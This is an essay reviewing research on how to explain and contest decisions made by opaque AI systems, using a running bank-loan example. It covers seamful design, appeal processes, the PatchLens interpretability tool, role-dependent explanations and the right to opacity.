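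Such records also expose staff to scrutiny. *Through the Looking-Glass* (2024), which studies AI systems that gather and present knowledge within companies, points out that workers see their colleagues and themselves through these systems. It recommends telling workers how the system fits into the organisation as well as how it works. A manager could use the bank's record to count how often Nadia overrides the model. If she expects that, she may let a doubtful refusal stand, or override it and leave the comment blank, and the next officer won't learn her reasons.

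*Investigating Explainability of Generative AI for Code through Scenario-based Design* (2022) extends social transparency to tools that write software. Participants suggested that knowing about other people's experience with a tool would help them decide when to take more control. These were ideas for features and, like the pricing mock-up, they do not show what happens when a team uses such records for months.

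### Mismatches worth showing

Seamful design comes from research on computers built into everyday surroundings. Designers in that field usually tried to hide the seams between one piece of technology and another, but others argued for showing some seams so that users could make use of them. The standard example is a map of where the wi-fi in a building is weak, which lets users see why their connection keeps dropping and where they could sit instead.

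In *Seamful XAI*, Ehsan and colleagues apply the idea to AI. They define a seam as a mismatch between what a system's designers assumed and the conditions in which others use it. In Ahmed's case, the seam is the difference between the model's limit of three loans and the regulations' limit of five. An explanation of the model shows why it refused him, and knowing about the seam also shows Nadia what the model could not have taken into account.

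They propose a process for finding seams before they cause harm, which a team at the bank could follow like this:

1. The team imagines a breakdown, such as the refusal of an excellent customer.
2. It works backwards by asking what it would have to do to make that breakdown happen, and at which stage of the system's life. One answer is to change the lending rules and leave the model alone.
3. It writes the seam down as an expectation and a reality. The team expected the model to follow the bank's current rules, but the rules change more often than the model does.
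4. It decides whether to show the seam, by asking what a user could do with the information.

The result for Nadia might be a line beside the model's answer that reads, "Last updated before the loan limit rose from three to five." Knowing this, she can send Ahmed's application for manual review. The team might hide other seams, such as a difference in how two databases store dates, because she could do nothing about them. The method differs from disclosing everything because it includes choosing what to hide.

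The researchers tried the process with 43 AI practitioners and users, who worked through scenarios based on real cases. They report that it helped participants foresee harms, trace them to causes and think of ways to use the seams. This supports it as a planning method, but no loan officer in the study made real decisions with a seamful system. The closest experimental evidence probably comes from Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' study of flat prices, in which a red notice helped people correct a model's mistakes by pointing to something outside its reasoning. However, those researchers already knew which flats would cause trouble.

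In many cases, a bank that knows its model is out of date should update it, not just add a warning label. But retraining and approving a model can take months, and Nadia still has to deal with applicants in the meantime. Other mismatches may be permanent, as when a company cannot get data from the region where it sells its product. A more serious weakness is that the team can show only the seams it has thought of. Perhaps nobody at Ahmed's bank connected the new regulation with the old model.

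### A way to challenge the decision

So far, all the information has gone to Nadia. Ahmed has a refusal letter and depends on her noticing the problem. Contestability means designing a system and the organisation around it so that people can challenge its decisions, individually and in general.

Kars Alfrink and colleagues drew together earlier research on how people can contest AI systems in *Contestable AI by Design* (2022). The features they recommend for a system include explanations, ways to request human review, and tools that let outsiders examine it. They also recommend changes to how organisations work, such as letting the people affected dispute a system during development and having third parties oversee it afterwards.

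If the bank's decisions were contestable, it would write to Ahmed with the reason for the refusal and instructions for objecting. He could reply that the limit is now five. A member of staff with the authority to overturn the decision would check the regulation, approve the loan and tell him so by a fixed date. The bank would then correct the model and look for everyone else it had refused for having four or five loans, so that applicants who did not complain would also benefit.

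Ahmed needed the reason for the refusal to make his case, so an appeal needs some explanation, though a brief one may be enough. An appeal also needs staff. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) argues that organisations have to give employees enough time to consider explanations, and that a human intermediary should convey them to the people affected. Nadia could be that intermediary if her targets allowed for it. For *Contestable Camera Cars* (2023), Alfrink and others showed 17 civil servants a video of an imaginary contestable camera car and interviewed them. The interviews suggested that cities would have to build up their capacity to develop and run such systems responsibly.

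Experiments on contestability have mostly measured how people feel about it, with mixed results. For *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), Mireia Yurrita and colleagues described loan decisions to 267 people. The possibility of appeal made the procedure seem fairer, while human oversight had no detectable effect. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (2020), Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues tested several forms of appeal against content moderation. None made the decisions seem fairer than they did without an appeal. Many participants objected to automation itself or to the goal of the moderation, which an appeal about one post cannot address. Neither experiment tested whether appeals lead to more correct decisions.

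Appeals are the only proposal here that organisations already use on a large scale, usually because the law requires them. In the United States, for example, private Medicare plans often require approval before treatment. The health-policy organisation KFF (2025) reported that in 2023 patients or their doctors appealed 11.7 per cent of these plans' refusals, and that insurers fully or partly reversed their decision in 81.7 per cent of the appeals. This means that about 96 of every 1,000 refusals were at least partly reversed, while about 883 were not appealed. The figures don't separate refusals that involved an algorithm from others, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. They still suggest that a working appeals process can correct many decisions but will miss many more.

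### Opening the model to non-experts

The seam in the loan case lies between a model and a bank's rules. In *PatchLens*, Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) look for a seam between a chatbot's interface and the model behind it. The interface presents a reply as a finished block of text, but the model runs again for each new token and computes a prediction at every position in the text it has received. PatchLens is a website where people without technical training can watch part of this process and interfere with it.

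It uses two techniques from mechanistic interpretability, the analysis of a model's internal computations. The *logit lens* translates the model's state after each layer into the words closest to it. The user sees a grid with a row for each token of the prompt and a column for each layer. The words often look unrelated to the answer in early layers and usually converge on it in later ones.

The grid shows what information is present at each point, but the model may not use all of it. *Activation patching* tests whether the model uses the information in a particular cell. The user enters "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", which the model completes with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in the city of", which it completes with "Rome". She then drags one cell from the first grid to the same layer of the second, and the model runs the second prompt again with that piece of its internal state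 replaced. In the researchers' example, the information in that cell was enough to change the answer to "Paris". The test doesn't show that the model stores the fact only there, or that the same cell would matter for other prompts.

Lincroft and colleagues compared PatchLens with Transformer Explainer, a popular site that uses GPT-2, a small language model, to teach the architecture of language models. They randomly assigned participants to use one of the two sites for about an hour.

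| | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 32 | 29 |
| Average score on a test of 13 questions | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Participants who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Median mental demand (0 to 10) | 7 | 8 |

The difference in test scores is inconclusive. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 2.78 fewer correct answers with PatchLens to 0.34 more, so PatchLens may have taught people noticeably less, and is unlikely to have taught them much more. One question used the term "weights", which the PatchLens tutorial did not teach, and this accounts for about a quarter of the gap. The difference in prompts is much clearer, but the PatchLens tutorial invited people to try their own prompt at every stage, so the tutorial, rather than the techniques, may have caused the difference.

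PatchLens users also rated their understanding above their test results on six of the nine topics, while the other group did so on only one. This pattern is descriptive and comes from a small sample, but it would be a bad sign in a tool meant to correct false ideas about chatbots.

The study did not test whether people used chatbots more sensibly afterwards. Lincroft and colleagues cite an experiment by Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru (2025) in which a short lesson on how ChatGPT works and its limits did not stop people from accepting its wrong recommendations, and made them ignore more of the correct ones. In another study, a two-hour workshop improved people's judgement of a model's answers, so the content and length of the teaching probably matter.

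PatchLens runs only on models whose developers have published the weights, so someone who wants to inspect the model behind ChatGPT has to inspect a different one instead.

### Explanations that depend on the reader's role

Other writers accept that some opacity will remain and ask how institutions should deal with it. Herrera and Calderón (2025), in *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw*, distinguish technical opacity from accidental opacity, which comes from avoidable causes such as missing documentation. They propose that an organisation first remove the accidental kind, then limit the effects of the rest by giving each group the explanation it needs and restricting what the system may do alone. People have to rely on institutional oversight, such as audits and review boards, for whatever they still can't understand. The organisation repeats the process as the technology and people's expectations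 change.

Whether an explanation is good depends on the reader's role. A developer needs technical detail to find faults, while an applicant needs to know why she was refused and how to object. In one illustration, a welfare agency sends automated rejections without reasons. Auditors find unclear language, missing documentation and no appeal process. The agency then starts to give specific reasons, cites the rules and adds a way to appeal. The useful changes are almost all administrative. The algorithm is as complex as before, but people can now dispute its results.

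In another illustration, a network helps radiologists find abnormalities on chest X-rays, and not even its developers can interpret it. The hospital doesn't let the network act alone, documents each diagnosis and gives patients the right to consult a human expert.

Herrera and Calderón count institutional secrecy as accidental, but companies such as Yelp kept their workings secret on purpose. A bank that profits from vague refusals may not fix them when someone points them out. Their argument from trust has a similar gap. They compare AI to vaccines, which people accept without knowing the biochemistry. But vaccines go through trials that measure whether they work, and regulators can withdraw them. The comparison supports relying on institutions that test systems and can stop them, but not on an institution that merely has a review board. The proposal is theoretical, and its cases are illustrations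 rather than results.

### Judgment in using opaque systems

Wood and Rebera argue that someone with sound judgment and minimal knowledge of what a system does can use it responsibly without understanding how it works. They draw on virtue ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that starts from good character. Their main examples are military. A targeting system may correctly identify an enemy soldier as a lawful target but miss a reason not to attack him. They think an experienced soldier can see such a reason without applying a rule, and that armies should train people to do this instead of hoping for explainable machines. They also describe judgment as a finite resource, which counts against giving one person a constant stream of decisions to check.

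Wood and Rebera argue, in part, that the moral judgment they describe cannot be written down as rules, since otherwise engineers could build it into the machine. This argument is less convincing for machine learning than for older software. Nobody can write down rules for recognising a face either, but networks learned to do it from examples. Machines may still be incapable of this kind of moral judgment, but the difficulty of stating its rules doesn't prove that.

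Wood and Rebera recognise that putting a person in charge guarantees little, because that person may be too slow, know too little about the system or defer to it out of habit. In the experiment on meals, most people deferred to the AI when its wrong suggestion appeared immediately, though trained officers may do better. Wood and Rebera's argument is philosophical, and they did not test it with users. A fair test would compare trained and untrained people on cases where the system is wrong.

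### People who do not want to be legible

Unlike all these proposals, which address people's wish to see more of an opaque system, the right to opacity concerns people who do not want systems to see more of them. The phrase comes from the Martinican writer Édouard Glissant, who claimed a "right to opacity" for everyone in *Poetics of Relation* (1990), when writing about colonialism and culture. He noticed that the French word for understanding, *comprendre*, contains the word for taking, and objected to the demand that people make themselves understandable on someone else's terms to be accepted. In his view, people can live and work together without fully understanding one another.

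The artist Zach Blas applied this to face recognition in his *Facial Weaponization Suite* (2011–14). He combined scans of many people's faces into shapeless masks that software could not recognise as faces. He made one from the faces of queer men, in response to research that claimed people could tell sexual orientation from a face. The masks are a protest and hardly a practical defence, but HCI research supports the concern behind them. In *The Misgendering Machines* (2018), Os Keyes reviewed research on software that infers gender from photographs, and found that nearly all of it treated gender as having two values. Even if such software were more accurate or better explained, many transgender people would still be subject to a judgment they never asked for.

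A right to opacity would differ from explanations and appeals as a remedy because it would let a person refuse to be assessed. Explanations and appeals both assume that the system will assess her, and an appeal often requires her to reveal more about herself. In lending, a right to opacity might protect an applicant who won't share two years of bank transactions. It would have to include a rule against penalising people who refuse, because it would help the applicant little if the bank could treat the missing records as a sign of risk.

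The right can also conflict with auditing. To find out whether a model treats an ethnic minority unfairly, an auditor generally has to know or estimate who belongs to it, and members may have good reasons not to tell the bank. An independent auditor could collect the information from volunteers without sharing it with the bank. But the volunteers might differ from the people who decline, so the audit could miss unfair treatment of those who most want to keep their ethnicity private.
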